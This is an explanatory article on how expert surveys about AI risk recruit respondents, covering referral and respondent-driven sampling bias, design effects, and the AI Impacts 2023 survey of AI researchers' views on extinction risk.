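# Expert surveys on AI risk: how recruiting respondents by referral affects what they show and how policymakers use them

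## What expert surveys measure and how their respondents are chosen

An expert survey is a survey of people who have special knowledge of a subject or professional responsibility for it. Researchers have surveyed computer scientists, forecasters and government staff about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and advocates and policymakers cite the results. The meaning of a result depends on who answered and what the researchers wanted to find out.

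In survey research, the population is the whole group that researchers want to describe, and the sample is the people who answer. A sample is representative if its answers come close to those the population would give. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. Fourteen of them claimed a representative sample, but the review found no consistent meaning behind the term.

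### Three reasons to survey experts

One group a researcher might survey is officials who work on AI, meaning the civil servants, regulators, military officers and intelligence analysts who buy AI systems, use them or write rules for them. The survey might have any of three purposes, and each calls for a different sample.

One aim is to describe what the profession thinks. To estimate what share of these officials expect AI to cause a serious accident within ten years, the sample has to contain junior and senior staff, enthusiasts, sceptics and people with no strong view in roughly their true proportions. It should include officials regardless of how much they know, because even those who have never thought about accidents are members of the profession.

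Another aim is to get the best available estimate of the risk itself. The officials then matter only for what they know about the accident. A dozen well-chosen engineers might serve this aim better than a thousand officials, even if the engineers' views were unusual for their profession, as long as they covered the serious positions on the question.

The remaining aim is to learn what decision-makers believe, perhaps to anticipate what a government will do. The accuracy of those beliefs again doesn't matter, since a minister's mistaken belief can shape a law as easily as a correct one. It also matters less whether the sample mirrors the workforce. The adviser who drafts a rule may have more influence than a hundred analysts elsewhere, so a sample that mirrors the workforce but misses that adviser doesn't meet this aim.

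If most officials in a survey call an AI accident likely, a newspaper can report the result as showing that officials are worried, that an accident is likely, or that government is about to act, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### How an elicitation differs from a poll

For the second aim, estimating a risk, specialists have developed a separate technique called expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgments from chosen experts. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk on consulting scientists for public policy, Morgan contrasted it with political polling. Pollsters need a statistically representative sample, while the organisers of an elicitation want the range of responsible judgment in a field, so they must include every major school of thought, however few people belong to it. Morgan also preferred to show the experts' answers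 side by side, because averaging answers from people who hold incompatible theories may produce a result that none of them believes.

The questioning also differs from a poll with one box for a percentage, which would record the first answer that came to mind. In Morgan's teaching example, a colleague estimates the drive to the airport and first gives 45 minutes as the longest it could take. When the interviewer asks whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a 60-minute drive and a missed flight, and raises his maximum to 65. The interviewer then asks for the minimum, then for the chances of various times in between, and leaves the best guess until last because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

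Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010) set out a seven-step procedure for eliciting expert judgement in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*. They reported that experienced practitioners think a panel needs at least six experts and gains little beyond twelve. A poll would need far more respondents. Knol and colleagues preferred face-to-face interviews to questionnaires and recommended asking experts for written reasons. Some organisers also include test questions to which they, but not the experts, know the answers, as a rough check on who judges well.

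One of the earliest formal methods is the Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which respondents see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Delphi studies traditionally aimed at consensus, but Knol and colleagues warned that this aim is not always appropriate, since disagreement among experts can be informative.

None of this creates knowledge that doesn't already exist. Morgan's first caution was that somebody must have predictive expertise on the topic, which becomes more doubtful the more outcomes depend on how individuals and societies behave. Much of AI risk depends on what companies, governments and criminals choose to do, so the caution is quite relevant here. Morgan also cautioned that words such as "likely" mean different things to different people. When members of a scientific advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency gave the lowest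 probability they would call "likely", their answers varied by a factor of about ten thousand. Officials asked in a survey whether an AI disaster is "likely" may therefore be answering several different questions.

### Six ways to find respondents

The cleanest way to choose respondents is to draw them at random from a list, called the sampling frame. Each person on the list then has a known probability of selection, so statisticians can calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population by chance. López (2022) describes an early example in *The effect of sampling mode on response rate and bias in elite surveys*. In 1959 the political scientist James Robinson drew 100 offices of members of the US Congress at random and sent three graduate students to Washington. They interviewed 45 members within a week, and Robinson had 90 interviews by the end of the term. For officials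 who work on AI, the equivalent sampling frame would be a government-wide staff list with the AI jobs marked.

The researcher could instead invite everyone on the same list, which is common when the population is small, as with a parliament. This removes chance from who gets invited, but the people who reply may still differ from those who don't.

Without a list, the easiest option is a convenience sample. *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013), written for the main US association of opinion researchers, defines this as a sample in which ease of finding or recruiting people is the primary consideration. A researcher might, for example, hand out questionnaires at a conference on AI in government. Officials who attend presumably care more about AI than those who don't, and those who don't attend cannot be selected. Convenience samples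 can still be useful. Baker and colleagues note that in trademark cases, US courts generally prefer interviews with passers-by in shopping malls to the usual alternative, a few handpicked witnesses. Similarly, a survey of fifty easily reached officials could be better evidence than three anonymous quotations in a newspaper.

Referral sampling, also called snowball or chain-referral sampling, finds respondents by asking people already contacted to suggest others. The researcher chooses a few initial respondents, called seeds, who pass on names or forward the invitation. The method began as a way of studying social networks. The sociologist James Coleman would ask a person to name a best friend, then interview the friend and ask the same question. In 1961 the statistician Leo Goodman gave the method a rigorous form that started from a random sample. Baker and colleagues observe that most later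 users started from whichever seeds they could reach, and so lost the properties Goodman had proved. A survey of AI officials that starts with the researcher's former colleagues lacks those properties too.

Peer nomination also relies on asking people for names, but the researcher asks specialists to name the best-qualified people in their field and builds a panel from the answers. Knol and colleagues describe an elicitation on air pollution whose organisers searched the literature for scientists with at least two papers on the subject, asked them for nominations and invited those whom most of their peers had named, with a limit of one expert per organisation. For *Different roles of electromagnetic field experts when giving policy advice*, researchers emailed the 50 most published authors on electromagnetic fields and health and asked each to name three to five subject specialists and three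 to five generalists known for advising on policy. Peer nomination among AI officials would produce a panel of those whom other officials respect, which suits an estimate of risk but would be a poor guide to what officials in general think.

In open self-nomination, the researcher publishes a link to the survey, and anyone who thinks they qualify may answer. Civil Service World's *Forget the official line*, for example, invited any UK official to fill in an anonymous survey. The method is cheap and reaches people whom researchers would not have found through any network. But the researcher does not control who sees the link or who responds, and anonymity makes it hard to check that respondents are officials.

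### Why researchers reach officials by referral

The best of these methods can't be used to survey officials who work on AI, because no public list of those officials exists. Governments themselves may lack one, in which case an outside researcher could hardly compile it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Department of Defense could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. The department had defined the relevant work roles but had not entered them in its personnel systems. In September 2025, GAO still listed its recommendation to finish the job as open, and the department expected to finish by the end of March 2027.

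Confidentiality rules further limit who can respond. The UK Government's Civil Service Management Code (2015) barred civil servants from taking part in their official capacity in surveys about attitudes to policy, "even unattributably". It also required them to get approval before any activity that drew on their official experience. A British official could therefore answer a questionnaire on AI policy only as a private person, and without approval could say nothing that came from the job. Some officials will accept those terms and others will decline, and the two groups may hold different views.

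Trust is another reason to recruit by referral. Scholars writing for the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva reported that members of policy elites may suspect a researcher's motives, dislike being a data point, or fear being identified. The scholars used cold calls and emails, but also their own contacts and introductions from friends and mentors. *Enlisting the gatekeeper* (Mendez, 2020) found that a chain of referrals can begin with the gatekeepers who control access to senior policymakers. Knol and colleagues report that staff of regulatory agencies were too busy to take part in an elicitation on genetically modified crops, and felt uncomfortable criticising another agency's risk assessment. An introduction from a trusted colleague helps reduce suspicion, but probably does less to recruit people who are too busy.

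López disputes the advice in many textbooks against sampling elites at random, which is based on the concern that too few will answer. López compared 282 samples of political, economic and social elites from 1959 to 2020 and found that those drawn at random had an average response rate of 80 percent, against 50 percent for the rest. Adjusting for differences between the surveys, such as face-to-face interviewing, shrank this advantage towards zero but never turned it into a clear disadvantage. On this evidence, the textbooks are wrong that random selection makes elites too hard to reach.

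The finding depends on having a list, however. López states that listing a population comes before sampling it, and the study covered people in prominent national positions, such as members of parliament and heads of large companies, who are easy to find. A researcher would do well to consider listing the chief AI officers of government departments in the same way and sampling them at random. But that list would miss an analyst who spends half the week on AI under the title "policy adviser". The Duck of Minerva scholars suggested that researchers can continue with referrals until the sample is representative if they know the limits of the population, but for AI officials those limits are unknown.

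Referral is often the only workable way to recruit respondents, and Baker and colleagues accept it as such for populations without a usable sampling frame. But *Negotiating with gatekeepers*, a guide to interviewing politicians, warns that recruiting through referrals can over-represent one political ideology. The cause is homophily, the tendency of people to know and recommend others like themselves. An official who worries about AI is likely to know colleagues who share the worry and to think of them first when asked for names. The size of the distortion depends on the shape of the network and the length of the referral chains, which statisticians can model. A 2026 survey of US national security professionals recruited through networks, so it faces this problem.

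### Response rates and the limits of size

Even a perfect list does not guarantee a good sample, because some people decline to answer. The response rate is the share of invited people who complete the survey. Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from those who don't. The two are easy to confuse, but a survey with a higher response rate can have more non-response bias. Suppose a government has 1,000 officials working on AI, and half of them are worried about it. If 40 percent of the worried officials and 20 percent of the others answer, the survey gets 200 worried replies and 100 unworried ones. The response rate is 30 percent, and the survey reports that two thirds of officials are worried. If 10 percent of each group had answered, the response rate would have been only 10 percent, but the survey would have correctly reported that half of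 officials are worried.

Seniority is one likely source of such differences. Walgrave and Joly (2017), in *Surveying individual political elites*, studied politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that those who hold or have held top posts, such as members of the executive, were less likely to take part. Losing these people harms a survey of decision-makers' beliefs more than losing any others would. When respondents refer others by forwarding a link, the researcher also cannot calculate a response rate, because nobody knows how many people received the link.

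A larger sample, which is a common reply to such concerns, reduces random error but not an error that pushes every batch of replies in the same direction. In the example above, a survey of ten such governments would bring in 2,000 worried replies and 1,000 others, and the worried share would still be two thirds.

The classic case of a biased sample is the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine that sent out 10 million mock ballots before the 1936 presidential election. It got 2.3 million back and predicted the wrong winner. George Gallup, whose poll set quotas for different kinds of voter, predicted the right one. Baker and colleagues note that the magazine had picked the winner in every presidential election from 1920 to 1932. A biased method can be right for years if the bias happens not to change the predicted winner.

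Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, measured the effect with modern data. A survey that recruited through Facebook received about 250,000 responses a week on whether American adults had had a COVID-19 vaccine. By May 2021 it overstated the true share, as counted by health authorities, by 17 percentage points. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited at random by post, was off by about four points. One reason for the Facebook survey's error was that graduates were more likely than others both to answer it and to be vaccinated. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 its estimate was no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of ten people. The large sample also produced a tiny margin of error, which made the wrong estimate look precise.

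Bradley and colleagues could work this out because they had a count of actual vaccinations. There is no comparable count of what officials think about AI. A researcher who surveys them by referral can describe how the first respondents were chosen and how long the referral chains were, but can't check the results against a true figure.

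## What theory and simulation show about referral samples

Statisticians can test referral sampling on populations whose traits they already know. Some calculate what a chain of referrals would produce in an idealised population. Others simulate thousands of referral surveys on a network whose members' traits are on record.

### From snowball samples to weighted estimates

In Goodman's 1961 design, each person in an initial random sample named a fixed number of others. The researcher then asked each newly named person to do the same, for a fixed number of rounds. Goodman mostly wanted to learn about relationships, such as how many pairs of people would name each other.

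*Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Heckathorn, 1997) proposed a version of referral sampling for "hidden" populations, which have no list of members to sample from and whose members may face a threat if they identify themselves publicly. Most of its users have been HIV researchers studying sex workers, men who have sex with men, and people who inject drugs. Officials who work on AI, especially intelligence analysts, are hidden in a similar sense.

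In respondent-driven sampling, each seed answers the survey and receives a few coupons to pass to acquaintances in the same population. Anyone who brings a coupon to the researchers can also answer the survey and receive coupons to pass on. Serial numbers on the coupons show who recruited whom, and each round of recruits is called a wave. *Measuring transnational social fields through binational link-tracing sampling* describes two rewards, one for answering and another for recruiting. Respondents recruit their peers instead of naming them, so people who don't want to take part can stay unknown to the researchers.

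People with many contacts still have more ways into the sample than people with few. In 2008, Volz and Heckathorn, in *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling*, dealt with this by treating the chain of referrals as a random walk, in which each step goes from one person to a randomly chosen contact. After enough steps, the chance that the walk lands on a given person is proportional to that person's number of contacts. The Volz–Heckathorn estimator therefore weights each respondent by the inverse of that number:

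estimated share = Σ(yᵢ / dᵢ) ÷ Σ(1 / dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the number of contacts that respondent i reports, and yᵢ is 1 if the respondent has the trait and 0 otherwise. A respondent with 20 contacts counts half as much as one with 10. Volz and Heckathorn applied the formula to a survey of 264 jazz musicians in New York. Union members made up 39.9 percent of the sample but only 23.8 percent after weighting, because they reported more contacts than other musicians. The share of men fell only from 73.7 to 72.0 percent.

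### What the estimator assumes

The weighting works only if, as Volz and Heckathorn assume, respondents report their number of contacts accurately and recruit at random from among those contacts. If one person could recruit another, the second must also be able to recruit the first. The chain must be long enough for the influence of the seeds to fade, which requires a path of acquaintances between any two people in the population. The mathematics also treats each respondent as recruiting one other person and allows the same person to enter the sample twice. In practice nobody enters twice, but this matters little if the sample is a small part of the population.

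In *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, Gile and Handcock (2009) add that homophily must be weak enough for the chain to move easily between groups. In *The Effect of Differential Recruitment, Non-response and Non-recruitment on Estimators*, Tomas and Gile (2010) point out that the standard estimators also assume that everyone invited responds.

Referral surveys of experts tend to violate several of these conditions. The researchers pick the seeds from people they know and may stop after one or two waves. Respondents forward a link or an email, which leaves no record of who recruited whom, and the questionnaire may not ask how many colleagues they could have invited. People who care about the subject are more likely to accept an invitation. In government, referrals may also go in only one direction, since a minister's adviser can easily send a survey to a junior analyst who would hesitate to send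 one back.

Health researchers, who use the method most, also have trouble meeting the conditions. *Viability of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling* notes that it is unclear how often studies meet them, because many don't report the necessary information.

### How seeds shape the result

Suppose a government has 1,000 officials who work on AI, and 30 percent of them are worried about it. Each has the same number of contacts. When asked to refer someone, worried officials name another worried official 65 percent of the time, while the others name a worried official 15 percent of the time. Without homophily, both figures would be 30 percent.

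The researchers know mostly worried people, so 80 percent of their seeds are worried. In the first wave, the worried share is 0.80 × 65 percent plus 0.20 × 15 percent, or 55 percent. The same calculation gives 42.5 percent for the second wave and 36 percent for the third. Each wave halves the gap between the worried share and 30 percent, because the two referral rates differ by 50 percentage points, or 0.5.

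The published result would normally combine all the waves, so it approaches the truth more slowly. The table assumes ten seeds and two successful referrals per respondent, and ignores the rule that nobody answers twice.

| Wave | New respondents | Worried share of the wave | Worried share of the sample so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 20 | 55% | 63% |
| 2 | 40 | 42.5% | 51% |
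| 3 | 80 | 36% | 43% |
| 4 | 160 | 33% | 38% |

A survey that stopped after one wave would find that 63 percent of officials are worried, more than twice the true share, even if every respondent answered honestly. Volz and Heckathorn advise leaving the seeds out of the estimate, which would lower the figure to 55 percent. If the researchers had started only from unworried officials, 15 percent of the first wave would have been worried. Two teams surveying the same government could therefore find a worried majority or a small worried minority, depending mostly on whom they already knew.

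How fast the bias fades depends on homophily. If worried officials named each other 86 percent of the time and the others named worried officials 6 percent of the time, the true share could still be 30 percent, but successive waves would now be 70, 62, 56 and 50 percent worried. *Measuring transnational social fields* reports Heckathorn's view that about four waves remove the bias from the seeds. That is roughly right for the first network, but in this more divided one the fourth wave is still 20 percentage points above the true share.

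Gile and Handcock tested the effect on 1,000 artificial networks of 1,000 people each, 20 percent of whom they labelled "infected". A tie between two infected people was five times as likely as one between an infected and an uninfected person. Each simulated survey reached 500 people, from either 6 seeds over six waves or 20 seeds over four. When the choice of seeds did not depend on infection, neither design showed appreciable bias. When all the seeds were infected, or all uninfected, the estimates were biased towards the seeds' infection status, more so with four waves than with six.

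In the simulations, dropping the seeds and the first wave removed nearly all of the bias. Dropping the second wave as well created bias in the opposite direction, because people can't enter the sample twice and the discarded waves already included many of the infected people. Gile and Handcock instead recommend learning in advance how the population divides and choosing seeds from every part of it. They advise surveying two groups separately, or not using the method at all, if the groups have almost no ties to each other. In a survey of AI officials, this might mean choosing separate seeds in defence, health and finance ministries, and some seeds known to be sceptical about AI risk.

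### Contacts, willingness and preference

Even a very long chain can settle on the wrong figure. Suppose the 300 worried officials have twice as many contacts as the other 700, perhaps because they go to more meetings about AI. The random walk then reaches each worried official twice as often, so they count as 600 against 700 for the rest and make up 600/1,300, or 46 percent, of the sample. If respondents report how many contacts they have, the estimator can correct this by giving each worried respondent half the weight of the others, which returns the estimate to 30 percent.

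Now suppose everyone has the same number of contacts, but worried officials respond at a rate of 60 percent and the others at 30 percent. If the researchers invited all 1,000 officials, 180 worried officials and 210 others would reply, so 46 percent of respondents would again be worried. Asking about contacts doesn't help this time, because everyone reports the same number and gets the same weight.

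Tomas and Gile give a formula that would correct the error by multiplying the number of unworried respondents by the ratio of the two response rates. Here the ratio is 2, so the corrected estimate is 180/(180 + 420), or 30 percent worried. But researchers would need to know the ratio, and people who ignore a survey don't reveal whether they are worried. In simulations, Tomas and Gile set response rates of 90 percent for one group and 60 percent for the other. All five estimators they tested were biased towards the group that answered more readily.

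Referral can make the problem worse than a direct invitation would. If each respondent in the example keeps asking contacts until one agrees, worried respondents will recruit other worried officials 79 percent of the time instead of 65, and the others will recruit worried officials 26 percent of the time instead of 15. The share of worried respondents then settles at 55 percent, because officials who agree to take part tend to recruit others who share their opinion.

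Respondents may also prefer to invite certain people. *Assessing respondent-driven sampling* (Goel and Salganik, 2010) describes a study of men who have sex with men in Brazil, in which participants tended to recruit those they thought took more risks and would benefit most from an HIV test. An official who receives a survey on AI risk might similarly forward it to a colleague who talks about the subject. When Gile and Handcock made infected contacts 20 percent more likely to receive a referral, the estimated infection rate rose by about the same amount whichever seeds they used.

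Volz and Heckathorn argued that non-random recruitment does no harm unless it is related to what the survey measures or to people's number of contacts, and that the evidence supported the assumption of random recruitment in most cases. But Reinoso, Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Inference from multivariate differential recruitment in respondent-driven sampling data*, say this assumption is often unrealistic. In a survey about AI risk, whom respondents recruit is probably related to the answers.

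Researchers cannot always tell from the record of referrals whether respondents favoured some contacts over others. Tomas and Gile give the example of a group that directs half of its referrals to outsiders. Its members may have chosen at random from a set of contacts in which half are outsiders, or they may have favoured their own group even though 70 percent of their contacts are outsiders.

Newer estimators try to measure such preferences and adjust for them. Reinoso and colleagues' estimator can adjust for several traits at once, such as a contact's occupation, the age difference between the two people and how often they talk. In their simulations, it outperformed estimators that assume random recruitment when similar people were more likely to know each other and respondents preferred to recruit certain contacts. But it requires data on who recruited whom and what each respondent's contacts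 are like. Officials could probably say how many of their contacts work in defence, but they might not know how many are worried about AI. The method is therefore better suited to correcting for a preference for people in the same department than for one based on shared opinions.

Even the question of how many contacts someone has is hard to answer accurately. *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics* (Avery, Macpherson and colleagues, 2021) uses data from 53 respondent-driven samples with 36,547 participants. The reported numbers of contacts were severely skewed, and they were imprecise for people with more than 15. Many officials could know more than 15 colleagues who work on AI, depending on what counts as knowing someone. An official who reports 50 contacts instead of 100 gets twice the weight.

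### How much precision referral costs

Apart from any bias, a referral sample gives researchers less information than a random sample of the same size. Because of homophily, the tenth worried official in a chain of worried officials adds little. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate from the sample divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. A design effect of 4 doubles the margin of error, because the margin is proportional to the square root of the variance.

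Suppose 111 officials answer a survey and half of them say they are worried. Under random sampling, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. With a design effect of 4, it would be about 19 points, the same as for a random sample of 28 people. The true share could plausibly be from 31 to 69 percent, and this range doesn't account for bias from the seeds or selective response.

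Rohe (2015), in *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects*, showed how the design effect depends on the average number of people each respondent refers and on λ, a measure of how divided the network is. In the worked example, λ is the difference between the two referral rates, 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. If each official recruited one other in a long chain, Rohe's formula would give a design effect of 3. If each recruited two and the sample grew from a single seed to about 111 people, the design effect would be about 4.

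Rohe also found a threshold at 1/λ² referrals per person, which is four in the example. Below it, the design effect levels off as the sample grows. Above it, the design effect keeps rising, so each additional respondent adds less information than the last. In the more divided network, where λ is 0.8, the threshold is only about 1.6. If each person in that network refers two others, halving the standard error takes more than eight times as many respondents, compared with four times under random sampling. Limiting each respondent to two or three coupons therefore helps keep a survey below the threshold. A survey link has no such limit, so an official who posts one to a mailing list could recruit dozens of people at once.

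Goel and Salganik measured design effects by simulating referral surveys on 85 real networks. One network linked 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, many of whom sold sex or injected drugs, or were partners of people who did. The other 84 were friendship networks in American schools. On each network, they ran 10,000 surveys of 500 people, starting from ten seeds, and compared the estimates with the true values. The estimates were almost exactly right on average but varied widely from survey to survey. The median design effect was 5.9 in the schools and 11.0 in Colorado Springs. For the survey of 111 officials, design effects of these sizes would mean margins of error of about 23 and 31 points.

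The usual methods for calculating a margin of error also failed to show the problem. A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true value in 95 percent of surveys. In the simulations, the median figure was 62 percent for the schools and 52 percent for Colorado Springs. The simulated conditions were favorable because respondents chose contacts at random, reported their number of contacts accurately and never refused to take part.

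For most traits in the simulations, weighting by number of contacts gave about the same overall error as using the raw share of the sample, because the trait had little to do with how many people someone knew. The exceptions were drug dealing, sex work and unemployment in Colorado Springs, where weighting reduced the typical error by 6 to 13 percentage points. For AI officials, weighting would matter only if worried and unworried officials differed much in how many colleagues they know.

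Officials in ministries may be more or less divided than people in schools and drug markets. When Gile and Handcock strengthened homophily in their artificial networks, the variance of the estimates rose to 3.5 times its earlier level. Goel and Salganik found a median design effect of 18.9 when they counted only school friendships in which both students had named each other. This suggests that referrals among close confidants could be less informative than referrals among looser acquaintances, which would be a problem for surveys that rely on trust to recruit officials.

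*An empirical examination of respondent driven sampling design effects* (2013) found lower design effects in field data from nine studies in six countries, ranging from 1.2 to 5.9 with a mean of 2.33. It suggested that an effect closer to 3 or 4 might be appropriate for planning. The field figures may be too low, because field researchers had to estimate the variance from their samples, whereas Goel and Salganik could repeat each survey 10,000 times. A design effect of 4 is a reasonable assumption for a survey of officials, but nobody has mapped a network of AI officials to check it.

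### What referral does well

Referral can still find people whom researchers could not reach otherwise. *Effectiveness of respondent-driven sampling for recruiting drug users in New York City* (2006) argues for the method on the premise that peers are better than researchers at locating and recruiting members of a hidden population. Gile and Handcock report that the New York sample was more diverse than a parallel one in which researchers chose whom to approach. Colleagues could similarly point researchers to officials who work on AI under job titles that don't mention it.

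The method has also done fairly well on a population with known characteristics. Gile and Handcock describe an experiment that recruited 159 of about 13,000 students at a residential university by email referral, and most of the confidence intervals contained the true values. Email referral among students is closer to a survey of officials than coupon referral among drug users is. But Goel and Salganik add that although the estimates were typically within five percentage points of the truth, most of the traits applied to fewer than 10 percent of students. An error of five points is large for a trait that rare, and a single survey can't show how much the results would vary if it were repeated.

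Referral samples can be more informative when the population is small. *Peer Esteem Snowballing* (2009) adapted methods for studying hidden populations for use in expert surveys. It concedes that the approach provides no robust measure of reliability, but argues that researchers who study a small population of experts can be confident of reaching a sizable proportion of it. Suppose a field has 80 specialists, 60 of them answer, and 40 of those are worried. Whatever the other 20 think, the worried share of the whole field must be between 50 and 75 percent. If instead 111 out of 1,000 officials answer and half are worried, the share among all officials could be anywhere from about 6 to 94 percent. To work out such a range, researchers need some idea of the field's size, which they might get when new referrals begin to repeat names they already have.

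High coverage also changes how researchers should analyse the answers. When a survey reaches nearly everyone, people with many contacts are not much more likely than others to be included, so giving their answers less weight creates an error. Gile and Handcock simulated surveys that reached 95 percent of a population in which infected people had three times as many contacts as the rest. The weighted estimate of the infection rate was less than half the true rate. For the 60 specialists, the unweighted share would probably be the better estimate.

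Referral may also help researchers find the most competent people. Specialists see one another's work and may know whose forecasts or technical advice have held up. Outsiders have to judge by publications and job titles, and much government work on AI leaves no public record. If people prefer to refer knowledgeable colleagues, the sample will be less representative of the profession, but its estimates of risk may be more accurate.

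However, peers may mistake agreement, seniority or visibility for competence. In a field split between people who worry about AI and people who don't, each camp may consider its own members the real experts. If so, the camp that supplies the first respondents will get most of the nominations. Researchers could start with respondents from both camps and give priority to people whom the other camp also names. They could also use test questions like those Knol and colleagues describe to check whether the most recommended specialists judge better than the rest.

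## Surveys of AI researchers drawn from publication lists

People who publish research on AI are easier to list than officials who work on it, because their names are on their papers. A survey team can list everyone who published at a set of conferences, find their email addresses and write to them. Nobody has to suggest a colleague, so seeds and referral chains can't bias the result. The results still depend on who replies and how the questions are worded.

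Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent an early questionnaire on advanced AI to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The surveys usually cited today are a series run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace led the 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 rounds. Her reply to critics, *FAQ* (October 2025), described the 2024 results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 round to represent the views of AI researchers.

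### How AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the 2023 results in a journal in October 2025, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They started with everyone who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. That gave about 21,800 names. They found email addresses for 20,066, of which 1,607 didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15 percent) responded.

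The team tried to attract people regardless of their opinions. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. In a pilot, the team offered one group $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes and offered another group nothing. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. It also sent several reminders.

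Most respondents saw only some of the questions, which the team assigned at random. It also gave random groups different wordings of the same question to measure how much the wording affected answers.

In one case, the wording of the question mattered a great deal. The team defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked half of the respondents how likely this was by certain dates, and the other half how many years it would take to reach certain probabilities. The first group gave a 50 percent chance of it happening within 34 years, and the second group within 17. The combined forecast was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round. But when the team asked about machines that could do every occupation, the combined forecast was 2116. It is hard to see why machines that could do every task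 would need about seven more decades to do every job.

### What the researchers said about extinction

The team asked about catastrophe in four ways. They asked every respondent to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They then asked each respondent one of three direct questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

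| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |

In the second row, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance, and nearly half of respondents gave at least 10 percent. Headlines based on these two figures would sound quite different. The mean was 16.2 percent because some respondents gave very high numbers.

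The median in the last row is oddly twice as high as the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind. Losing control of AI is one way those advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The difference is smaller than the medians suggest. Most people answer in round numbers, and about half of each group answered 10 percent or higher, so a difference of four percentage points in that share, some of which may be chance, was enough to move the median from 5 to 10.

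Other answers make it hard to describe these researchers as either alarmed or unconcerned. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 55 percent said people's concerns about future AI risks came "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. But 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 percent in 2016.

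Grace concedes that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and the questions don't separate literal extinction from permanent disempowerment.

### Whether the questions presuppose the risk

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that runs the AAAI conference, objected that the questions presuppose existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that such wording promotes the idea of an existential threat. It also reported critics' view that attention to speculative futures distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

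The objection is partly valid for the first question in the table. A researcher who thinks high-level machine intelligence will never exist has to answer as if it will, and the only example of an extremely bad outcome is extinction. But the three direct questions don't include that assumption, and a larger share of respondents gave at least 10 percent to each of them. If the assumption were producing the worry, one would expect that share to be smaller.

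Asking people for the probability of extinction prompts them to think about it, and they may type 5 percent without having held any view before. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events.

Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable machines also gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest, so reflection doesn't seem to shrink the estimates. These are reasonable points about rounding, but they don't show that respondents who had barely considered the subject were reporting a belief they already held rather than making one up on the spot.

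Grace argues that the survey is useful because people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the answers show that some do. The survey is much better evidence of opinion in the profession than of the size of the risk. Grace doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable. Researchers disagree so widely that most of them must be far from the truth, and Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

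### Who answered and who didn't

The other main objection is that 85 percent of the people contacted didn't respond. Grace answers that a 15 percent response rate is normal for a survey of this size. Hamilton (2003) analyzed 199 surveys and found a median response rate of 26 percent, but suggested a rate of around 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This comparison supports the team's competence, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample.

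The team's comparison of respondents with non-respondents is more useful. The team could make this comparison, which isn't possible when a survey spreads by forwarded link, because it had everyone's name. It looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely. Few of these traits were strongly related to opinions about high-level machine intelligence. However, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected it sooner and put the risk higher, so including more of them would probably have raised the figures.

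However, a public profile doesn't show what someone thinks about extinction risk. Two professors of the same age with similar citation counts could hold opposite views, and one might accept the survey invitation while the other declines.

Grace offers indirect evidence on this. Only about 15 percent of the people who opened the questionnaire left without answering anything, and extinction didn't come up until the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end. Grace calculated that the median would still be 5 percent even if the people who dropped out or skipped questions were the least worried of all. In 2022, Grace also tried invitations with the logos of different organisations, some associated with AI safety, and saw no systematic effect on response rates, although this wasn't a careful experiment.

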